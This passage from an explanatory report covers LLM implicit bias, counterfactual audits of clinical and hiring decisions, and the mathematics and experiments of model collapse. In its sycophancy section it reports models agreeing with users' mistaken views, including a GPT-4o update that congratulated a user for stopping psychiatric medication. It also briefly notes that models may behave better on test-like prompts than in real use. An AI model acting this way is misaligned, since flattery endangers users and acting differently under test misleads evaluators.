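Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar split with a word test. GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotype without giving evidence. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Because the test forces a choice and both words have meanings unrelated to people, the result shows an association that may not affect decisions. In a second test, the models also made biased decisions, such as suggesting the executive job for a white candidate and the secretarial one for a Black candidate, although that bias was weaker.

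Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning can therefore greatly reduce hidden bias, but not in every model. The GPT row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop.

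*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced group names with hints, such as "prays namaz" instead of "Muslim". When the text didn't contain the answer, the average bias score of eight open models rose from 0.05 with the group named to 0.31 with a hint. Three small commercial models were much less biased than the open models when given hints: Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini still guessed in 58% of these cases, where the correct answer was "unknown", but its guesses mostly didn't follow stereotypes.

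Naming a group in the prompt doesn't always suppress bias. In side-by-side comparisons by Kondapally and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model showed larger gaps when the prompt named the dialects.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes. It is not a bias about a social group, but it is dangerous when a doctor wants a second opinion. If she has the wrong dose in mind, the model is more likely to repeat her error when she asks "5 mg per kg is right for him, isn't it?" than when she asks what the dose should be.

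Post-training encourages models to agree with users because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had, among other things, congratulated a user for stopping psychiatric medication. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

SycEval, a 2025 test from Stanford, found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases on mathematical and medical questions. Some of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the rate of harmful changes is lower. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions and found that the answers shifted with the asker's apparent politics. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this.

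### Less-used languages

A model has less text to learn from in Norwegian than in English, and much less in Sami, so its answers in those languages are likely to be worse. Recent measurements are scarce. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured how far models' forecasts lean towards good outcomes. A Gemini Flash model scored 5.1 in English, 6.0 in Spanish and 7.5 in Chinese, with Arabic, Korean and Russian in between. The same question can therefore get a more optimistic answer in another language. But these scores don't measure accuracy, and all six languages are major ones.

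A user's command of English may also affect how accurately a model answers. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered the same multiple-choice questions less accurately when a short biography said that the user's English was weak.

### What training can and cannot remove

Cleaner training text helps, but *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that it won't be enough, because models exaggerate the biases in their data and add new ones, such as a preference for text written by other models. The 60/40 example supports this, since the output could be 100% male even if 60% of patients really were men.

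Developers can also train directly against a bias. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between their scores shrank for about half of the 12 traits. When it saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. A developer who tested only separate ratings would have overestimated the improvement.

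*GRADIEND* (2025) describes a method of changing a model's parameters to alter its gender bias. It reports that moderate changes left the model's language ability intact, but larger ones could damage it.

Instructions in the prompt can reduce bias without retraining. When Vedula and colleagues added a request for fairness and five worked examples, the open models' average bias score with hints fell from 0.31 to 0.06. For caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia, the average was still 0.23, and one model scored 0.56.

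## How to test for bias in high-stakes use

A hospital that buys a model usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can measure whether the model treats groups of patients differently. The main method is the counterfactual test, in which staff run the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex, and compare the answers. For example, a hospital could test whether its model recommends weaker painkillers for women by taking the notes of past fracture patients and making a male and a female version of each. Staff would run both versions several times and count how often each gets the stronger drug. Doctors would then judge whether anything in the cases justifies any difference.

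### Choosing cases and changing one detail

Real cases are the best starting point because they have the same gaps and abbreviations as the notes the model will process in use. The test works only if the changed detail should make no difference to the answer. Rickman (2025) began *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* with 2,030 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority. Rickman removed those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, for example, because swapping the sexes would not give a comparable situation. After further exclusions, such as duplicates and long texts, 617 remained. A language model rewrote each one for the other sex, and a program checked that the two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence.

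The test cases must also allow the model's answer to vary. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, first tried cases that included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied that number every time, which would have hidden any bias, so the researchers removed the ratings.

If a test changes several details at once, nobody can tell which one affected the model's answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a design that changes only one. The model rates the urgency of a bare case, then of the same case with a single added phrase about, for instance, the patient's housing or insurance.

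A tester who signals race or sex through names needs several names for each group. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 rated pain slightly lower for patients with white male names than for every other group. Nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. On a ten-point scale, the other groups' average rating was 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. A tester who had used only Greg Baker would have mistaken the effect of one name for a difference between groups.

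### Repeating each version

Models can give different answers to identical prompts, so a hospital has to measure this noise before it can interpret any difference between patients. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a Claude-based agent ten times on each of 16 invented emergency cases. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs with identical prompts. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the noise in three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but not in one used over the internet.

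Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes when the patient's group changes. Subtracting the noise from the flip rate doesn't give the size of the bias. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + δ²,

where δ is the difference between the two versions' chances of getting a "yes". Suppose the model suggests an opioid for the male version of a fracture case 60% of the time and for the female version 50% of the time. Two runs of the male version will disagree 48% of the time and two runs of the female version 50%, which averages 49%. A male run and a female run will disagree 50% of the time. A ten-point gap in treatment has raised the flip rate by a single point.

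The direction of the flips is much more informative. In this example, only the man gets the opioid in 30% of pairs, and only the woman gets it in 20%. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man gets the opioid, and c is the number in which only the woman does. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 pairs, b is 30 and c is 20, so χ² is 1.6 and the hospital can't rule out chance. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, χ² is 19.6, and a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

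A 5% significance threshold produces a false alarm in up to one of every 20 comparisons where no difference exists. A hospital that compares many groups, drugs and models should therefore set a stricter threshold.

### Asking experts whether a difference is justified

A significant difference between answers may be medically correct rather than biased. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, expert graders judged that the answers should be the same for 91% of the counterfactual pairs. For the other 9%, giving identical answers could have been a mistake.

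Experts also need to be asked about a decision that makes sense in their field. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a test in which experts agreed with the researchers' labels for 92% of lending cases and 88% of hiring cases, but only 67% of triage cases. The test treated triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, as a choice between escalating and declining. The clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage sets priorities and turns nobody away.

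### What clinical audits have found

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest counterfactual tests in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as others. Clinical need can't explain these gaps, since only the patients' backgrounds changed.

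Bias in a summary is harder to count because there are no yes-or-no answers to compare. Rickman had two 2024 models summarise the 617 pairs of care records and compared the words they used. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes. Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" described men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked for invented diagnoses and found 18 in all the summaries, so Gemma had mostly left out or softened women's problems. A care manager who read only the summaries could conclude that the man needed more help.

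The tool used to measure bias can be biased too. Rickman discarded one program that scores the tone of a text because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on triage, using 9,346 pairs of cases built from real emergency records at a Boston hospital. The models rated each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5, at a temperature of 0. The share of ratings that changed when the patient's name and sex were switched ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. When DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings differed, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. In its chest pain cases, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash and close to even for the other three models.

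Young and Matthews treat all five flip rates as evidence of sensitivity to gender, but they measured noise directly only for Gemini. Another part of their study suggests that much of the flipping in some models was noise. They reran every pair without name, age and sex, which should make the two versions identical. DeepSeek's ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% originally. The imbalance between women and men disappeared, so DeepSeek does seem to be biased, but the evidence is that imbalance rather than the flip rate. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, so very little of its flipping was noise.

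The November 2026 pain study covers 17 models in 24 set-ups, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, which gave 1,386 comparisons with a white man. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Six stood out within a single set-up, and all six favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group, since the same white man got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

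This is good evidence that current models don't rate one group's pain much lower than another's in written cases. It is weaker evidence about drugs, because most of the useful data came from only 50 cases, and Young and Matthews could not rule out a gap of five percentage points in about half of the comparisons of high doses. DeepSeek's imbalance in triage amounts to a gap of about four points, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

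### Hiring audits

Researchers borrowed the counterfactual test from studies that sent employers matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US jobs and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Most of these newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women.

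An audit of a different decision can find the opposite bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions with the same work history. On average, every model's estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in wording, such as describing women as "empathetic" and men as "decisive". In a separate test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. The two audits used different cues and mostly different models, so the type of decision may not fully explain their opposite results. An employer should still test every decision it delegates to a model.

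The form of the question also matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested for bias in hiring, lending and medical triage using applications that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. Whether the model rated or ranked the applications affected the results about as much as the names did.

Employers and their suppliers also face legal risk. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

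### Comparing real groups

A counterfactual test shows how a model responds to a changed detail. It doesn't show how well the model serves the women and men who actually come to the hospital, who differ in age, illness and much else. For that, the hospital has to compare results for real groups. Suppose the model recommends which patients should have a heart scan. Three common measures of a gap are:

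- **Difference in recommendation rates:** P(scan recommended | woman) − P(scan recommended | man).
- **Difference in missed-case rates:** P(no scan recommended | woman with heart disease) − P(no scan recommended | man with heart disease).
- **Difference in calibration:** P(heart disease | woman with scan recommended) − P(heart disease | man with scan recommended).

P is the probability, or share of patients, and the vertical line means "among". If the model gives several levels of risk instead of a yes or no, the hospital can compare calibration at each level.

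When a disease is more common in one group, these three differences can't all be zero. In this invented example, heart disease is twice as common among the men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with heart disease | 200 | 100 |
| Scans recommended | 300 | 150 |
| Scans recommended for patients with heart disease | 180 | 90 |
| **Recommendation rate** | **30%** | **15%** |
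| **Missed-case rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Share of recommended scans that find disease** | **60%** | **60%** |

The model misses the same share of sick men and sick women, and its recommendations are equally reliable for both, but it recommends scans for 300 men and 150 women. The hospital could equalise the recommendation rates by scanning 300 women, but even if it found all 100 women with the disease, only 33% of their scans would detect it. If it instead scanned 150 men, it would miss at least 50 of the 200 who were sick, or 25%.

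A short calculation shows that no model can escape this. Let p be the share of a group with the disease, r the recommendation rate, m the missed-case rate and c the share of recommended scans that find disease. Both r × c and p × (1 − m) give the share of the group that is sick and gets a scan, so

r × c = p × (1 − m).

If r, c and m are the same for both groups, p must be the same too, unless the model misses every case. If p differs, even a perfect model, with m = 0 and c = 1, would recommend scans at different rates for the two groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result about calibration and error rates.

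A model can score well on one measure of bias and badly on another, so testing only one can miss a problem. In Young and Matthews' triage study, DeepSeek-V3.1 was very well calibrated: among patients with the same urgency rating, actual hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet it gave women the less urgent rating about twice as often as men with identical symptoms.

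For a dangerous disease, the missed-case rate is usually the most important measure, but calculating it requires knowing who had the disease. Young and Matthews count a patient as underrated if the model's rating was less urgent than the hospital staff's. If the staff had underrated a woman with chest pain, a model that repeated their mistake would count as correct.

### How many cases a test needs

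Suppose the model makes errors for 10% of men and 12% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, the hospital needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 men and 3,800 women. Smaller gaps need far more, and telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700 in each group.

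If the errors are missed cases, only patients with the disease count toward the sample. When one woman in ten has the disease, the hospital needs the records of about 38,000 women to find 3,800 who have it.

Testing with counterfactual pairs usually takes fewer cases, because both versions share everything that makes a case easy or hard. Only pairs in which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other contribute to the gap. If d is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)². The table shows this number for the same gap, between 10% and 12%.

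| Pairs in which only one version has an error | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 4% (3% for the woman, 1% for the man) | 780 |
| 10% (6% and 4%) | 1,960 |
| 19.6% (errors unrelated between versions) | 3,840 |

In the last row, pairing only saves the hospital from having to find separate men and women. Noise pushes a test towards that row. If two identical runs differ in 8.7% of comparisons, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found, the hospital should expect to need at least 1,700 pairs. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, but it can't make up for a small number of cases. The first part of the pain study used up to 60 pairs per group, but they came from only six cases, which is too few to show how a model treats pain in general.

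### What these tests miss

An overall result can hide opposite results in smaller groups. In the triage study, Gemini 3 Flash gave women the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as men. The ratio was 2.13 among patients aged 65 and over, but 0.91 among those under 45, where men received the less urgent rating slightly more often. Testing combinations of traits quickly increases the number of runs needed. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* crossed five traits with two values each, such as high or low income, which made 32 versions of every case. The researchers ran each version 25 times, for a total of 800 runs per case for each model.

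Testers can also overlook indirect cues to a patient's race. Audits often state race outright, but real notes may reveal it through a name, an address or a way of speaking. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often models identified race from different cues. GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black 99.3% of the time when the prompt said so, 9% to 36% of the time from a name alone, depending on the type of name cue, and about 10% of the time from dialect. A model may therefore react to a stated race but not to a name, although Hofmann and colleagues found more prejudice with dialect than with a stated race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines such indirect cues in emergency triage.

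A model may behave better on a short case that looks like a test than in real use. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models may not have recognised the earlier cases as tests, because a longer prompt could weaken an instruction in other ways. Either way, the hospital should test with its own notes and instructions, in the software its doctors will use.

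A model that undertreats everybody equally will pass every comparison between groups. Only a check against good medical practice can reveal that problem.

### What to do about a gap

The simplest remedy is to remove the detail from the prompt. A patient's sex rarely matters to the choice of painkiller for a broken wrist, so the hospital could leave it out, although a mention of a past pregnancy would still reveal it. Removing details that do matter can make the answers worse. When Young and Matthews took out name, age and sex, DeepSeek's imbalance in triage disappeared, but its agreement with the staff's ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Age is relevant to triage, so removing it may explain part of the fall. Gemini's agreement barely changed, and Nemotron's fell by more than half.

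Telling a model to ignore demographics is less reliable. In the same study, this instruction reduced Gemini's imbalance from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. The flip rates of Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-4.1 Nano rose to 34% and 38%, roughly three times their previous levels or more. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the staff.

The hospital could also change the task. The model might list the findings in the notes while a doctor chooses the drug. Or it might rate patients one at a time, since Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison generally made dialect bias worse. Another model may do the same job without the gap, as Llama 3 did in Rickman's study.

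If the gap occurs mostly in one kind of case, extra review can target those cases. A hospital that used DeepSeek-V3.1 for triage could have a nurse recheck every woman with chest pain whom the model rated as low urgency. Rechecking everyone with chest pain would take more time but would also catch the men whose urgency the model underrated. An employer should get legal advice before giving extra review to only one group of applicants.

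Because the same fix helped one model and harmed another, the hospital has to repeat the test after each change, preferably on new cases. If a gap remains that could seriously harm patients, the hospital should stop using the model for that task.

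## How repeated training on generated text causes model collapse

Model collapse develops over a series of models, whereas a hospital can find hallucination and bias by testing the one model it uses. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), replacing their earlier name, "model dementia", after feedback that it trivialised dementia. Their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, set out the theory more fully and tested it on a language model.

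They study the kind of training loop that He and colleagues ran on radiology reports, in which each generation of the model trains on the previous one's output. In general, a new data set can mix the latest model's output with earlier data and the original human data in any proportions. The main theorems cover the harshest case, in which each model trains only on the previous one's output.

### Early and late collapse

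In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails, the rare cases at the edges of a distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has a much smaller variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose most patients in the invented hospital stay for three to five days and a few stay for two months. After early collapse, a model that writes patient records would no longer produce two-month stays, though the average stay might hardly change. After late collapse, nearly every patient it describes would stay for about the same number of days, and that number might be wrong.

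### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

- **Finite samples** (statistical approximation error). A limited data set never reproduces the proportions of its source exactly, and it may miss rare cases altogether. This is the main cause.
- **Limited expressiveness** (functional expressivity error). The model may be unable to represent the data. If a disease mostly strikes people aged about 20 and about 70, a single bell curve fitted to their ages will peak near 45, where there are hardly any patients.
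- **Imperfect learning** (functional approximation error). The training procedure may not find the best parameters, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent them.

Without the other two errors, limited expressiveness introduces error only in the first generation. The bell curve in the example misrepresents the real patients' ages, but the next model learns from ages drawn from a bell curve, which it can match perfectly. Sampling error recurs because each model learns from a new sample.

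A more flexible model can represent the original data more accurately, but it can also fit chance features of one sample and pass them on to the next model, so greater flexibility doesn't necessarily help prevent collapse.

### How a rare event disappears

The simplest case isolates sampling error. The "model" is just a table of how often each event occurred in its training data, and it generates new events with those probabilities. Suppose the table gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 and generates 1,000 events. The chance that this one is missing is

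(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The event also has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and a 26% chance of appearing more often. If it appears twice, its probability in the next table is 1 in 500. On average its probability stays at 1 in 1,000, so sampling isn't biased against rare events. But if the event is missing, its probability in the next table is zero, and it can never reappear.

If the loop continues forever, an event with an original probability of q disappears with a probability of 1 − q, which is 99.9% for the event in the example. The process stops changing only when a single event is left, and each event then has a probability of either 0 or 1. Since an event's average probability across all possible histories is still q, it must be the one left in a share q of them. The rare event in the example therefore replaces everything else in one history out of 1,000.

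Nobody can reverse the loss by studying the generated data. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) illustrates this with two distributions that differ in how many extreme values they contain. Once sampling has cut off those values, both distributions produce the same data, so nobody can tell from the data which distribution they came from.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the time needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. The table applies their formula to words that make up a tiny part of a very large data set.

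| Occurrences in the original data | Chance of loss after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that models that learn almost perfectly from large samples would take a very long time to forget fairly common words. The rarest words are still at risk from the first generation onward.

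Unlike a frequency table, a real language model gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, so an event missing from one data set may come back in a later one. This could slow collapse. But the model also learns imperfectly, which adds errors that the table doesn't make and could speed collapse up.

### Why the variance shrinks

The other main theorem concerns quantities such as age or blood pressure. At each generation, a program calculates the mean and variance of its data, fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with those values, and draws a new sample of the same size from the curve. The original data need not follow a bell curve, as long as they vary. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, as the number of generations grows:

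- the variance falls to zero with probability 1;
- the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit.

The distance here is the Wasserstein-2 distance. Its square, for two bell curves, is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations.

The variance vanishes even though the program uses an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average, because errors multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. After one error of each kind, the variance is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. After five of each, it is 0.24. The average variance over all possible histories stays at the original value only because a few histories with many overestimates have a very large variance.

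The same thing happens with real estimates, but more slowly. With n samples per generation, each new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor whose average is 1. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves that the average logarithm of this factor is below −1/(n − 1). For large samples, the average logarithm is very close to that value.

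With 101 samples, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.01 per generation. Halving the variance lowers its logarithm by ln 2, or 0.693, so it typically takes about 69 generations. After 690 generations, the typical variance is about a thousandth of the original. With a million samples, the first halving takes roughly 690,000 generations.

The growing expected distance is a weaker reason for concern than it sounds. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, calculate the expected squared error of the variance when the program already knows the mean:

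[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1] × σ⁴

Here T is the number of generations and σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples and 690 generations, the average squared error is about 860,000 × σ⁴. A few extreme histories make the average this large. In a typical history, the variance has almost vanished by then, so the squared error is just under σ⁴.

Ott proves that in any single history of models, the distance settles at a finite value. Developers will go through only one such history, so the vanishing variance is a better guide to what they should expect.

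Larger samples delay the collapse, and samples that grow fast enough prevent it. In Ott's analysis, the variance falls to zero if the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … is infinite, where each n is one generation's sample size. Increasing the sample size by a fixed amount each generation isn't enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Doubling it each generation is enough, but after twenty doublings the sample would be about a million times as large as the first. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimates are substantially biased, the samples have to grow even faster.

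### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on generated text with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained the pretrained model further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The resulting artificial data set was as large as the original, and they used it to train the next model. They continued to generation 9 and ran each version of the experiment five times.

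The program chose the text by five-way beam search rather than by drawing each token at random. At every step, beam search extends several possible continuations and keeps the five most probable. It finally outputs the most probable one.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text it had not trained on. OPT-125m's perplexity was 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

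In one version, the later models trained only on generated text, and the paper reports that performance worsened by "20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures must be the increase in perplexity, not the final score, because the model trained on real text already scored 34 and the results chart runs from 35 to 60. Perplexity therefore rose from 34 to between 54 and 62. The later models were much worse than the first but still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before any training on it.

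In the other version of the experiment, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation. However, these models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained data may not account for the whole difference between the two versions.

Over successive generations, more and more of the generated text consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of tails. But later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated. These were new errors that had accumulated along the way.

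One example begins with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture that dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages. By generation 9, the text was about a place "home to some of the world's largest populations of" jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

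The example is a single prompt, and the first answer was already wrong. In the 2023 paper, Shumailov and colleagues said they could detect only early signs of collapse in language models that start from a pretrained model, and the perplexity scores are consistent with that.

They also checked whether repeated phrases were causing the damage. When they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. Repetition was therefore not the only cause, although the penalty can itself make the training data worse by forcing a model to choose less suitable words.

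### Objections to the experiment

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily repeat the experiment with larger models trained from scratch, but they decided against it because of the carbon emissions. The mathematics of sampling applies to models of any size, but the experiment can't show how quickly a large one would degrade.

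Another objection is that the harsher version discards all the original data after the first generation, which developers have no obvious reason to do. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human-written data as a simple remedy, and the milder result when 10% of the original data was kept supports this.

A more basic problem is that the experiment uses beam search, which narrows the output by itself. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that beam search makes even a model trained only on human text write repetitively. The theorems explain how random sampling loses rare events, whereas beam search leaves out less likely continuations by design. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sampling error causes collapse in language models.

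Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested six ways of choosing tokens in a similar loop on WikiText-2, using two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Perplexity started at about 29 for GPT-2 and about 13 for SmolLM2. The table gives their perplexity at generation 9, with no human-written continuations in the training data after the start.

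| Way of choosing tokens | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 83 | 90 |
| Five-way beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Random, from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% | 49 | 22 |
| Random, from the 50 most probable tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Random, at a temperature of 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Random, with the model's own probabilities | 59 | 15 |

Repeated training on text generated with beam search made SmolLM2's perplexity more than six times as high, while training on text sampled using the model's own probabilities raised it by only about 10%. Drayson and colleagues call the collapse under beam search and the other non-random method "unrealistic", since developers rarely use these methods for open-ended writing, and left both out of their later experiments.

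GPT-2's perplexity doubled even when the model generated text by sampling randomly from its own probabilities. Its wording became more varied, rising from 95 to almost 100 on a measure where human text scored 89. But its similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GPT-2 seems to have accumulated errors rather than lost variety, so a check for repetitive text would have missed the damage.

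A temperature of 0.9 is slightly below 1, but its effect builds up over generations. Suppose that a model writes "fracture" in 1% of reports and "no fracture" in the other 99%, and that each new model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly. The odds against "fracture" start at 99 to 1, and each generation at this temperature raises them to the power 1/0.9. After ten generations, only about one report in 530,000 would report a fracture, even without sampling error. In the tests by Drayson and colleagues, this temperature reduced the variety of both models' wording by about 70%.

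The objections show that the *Nature* experiment probably overstates how fast models collapse when text is generated in ordinary ways, but they don't refute the mechanism. The design also slowed collapse in one respect, because the models in every generation continued passages of real Wikipedia text. This kept them closer to the original data than if they had written everything themselves.

### Who is in the tails

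Shumailov and colleagues warn that losing rare events would make models less fair, because such events "are often relevant to marginalized groups". For example, the smallest share of African American English that Deas and colleagues found in a training collection was 0.007% of documents. If a model reproduced that share and generated 10,000 documents, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them contained the dialect.

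The same argument applies to rare diseases, although the *Nature* paper doesn't mention them. Each affects few patients, but there are many of them. Suppose the invented hospital has 20,000 patient summaries, in which 100 rare diseases appear three times each. If its model behaved like the frequency table and learned only from generated summaries, about 5 of the diseases would disappear in the first generation and about 60 within ten. The hospital might not notice if it counted only the total number of patients with rare diseases, because that total would still be 300 on average, even though only about 40 of the diseases remained.

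## Whether current models are collapsing

The largest current models show no sign of collapse in their average performance. They could still be losing rare knowledge, because an average hardly changes when rare cases disappear. The risk depends mainly on whether developers keep the human-written data. Shumailov and colleagues discarded these data after the first generation in the harsher version of their experiment. Later researchers tested what happens when developers keep them.

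### Replacing the data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two training loops. In replacement, each new model trains only on the previous model's output. In accumulation, each new model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

For the mathematics they used linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A hospital could use it to predict a patient's length of stay from age, blood pressure and so on. The first model learns from T real cases. Each model then produces T synthetic cases by predicting a number for each and adding random noise. The expected error of the nth model is:

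- **Replacement:** E = n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)
- **Accumulation:** E = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

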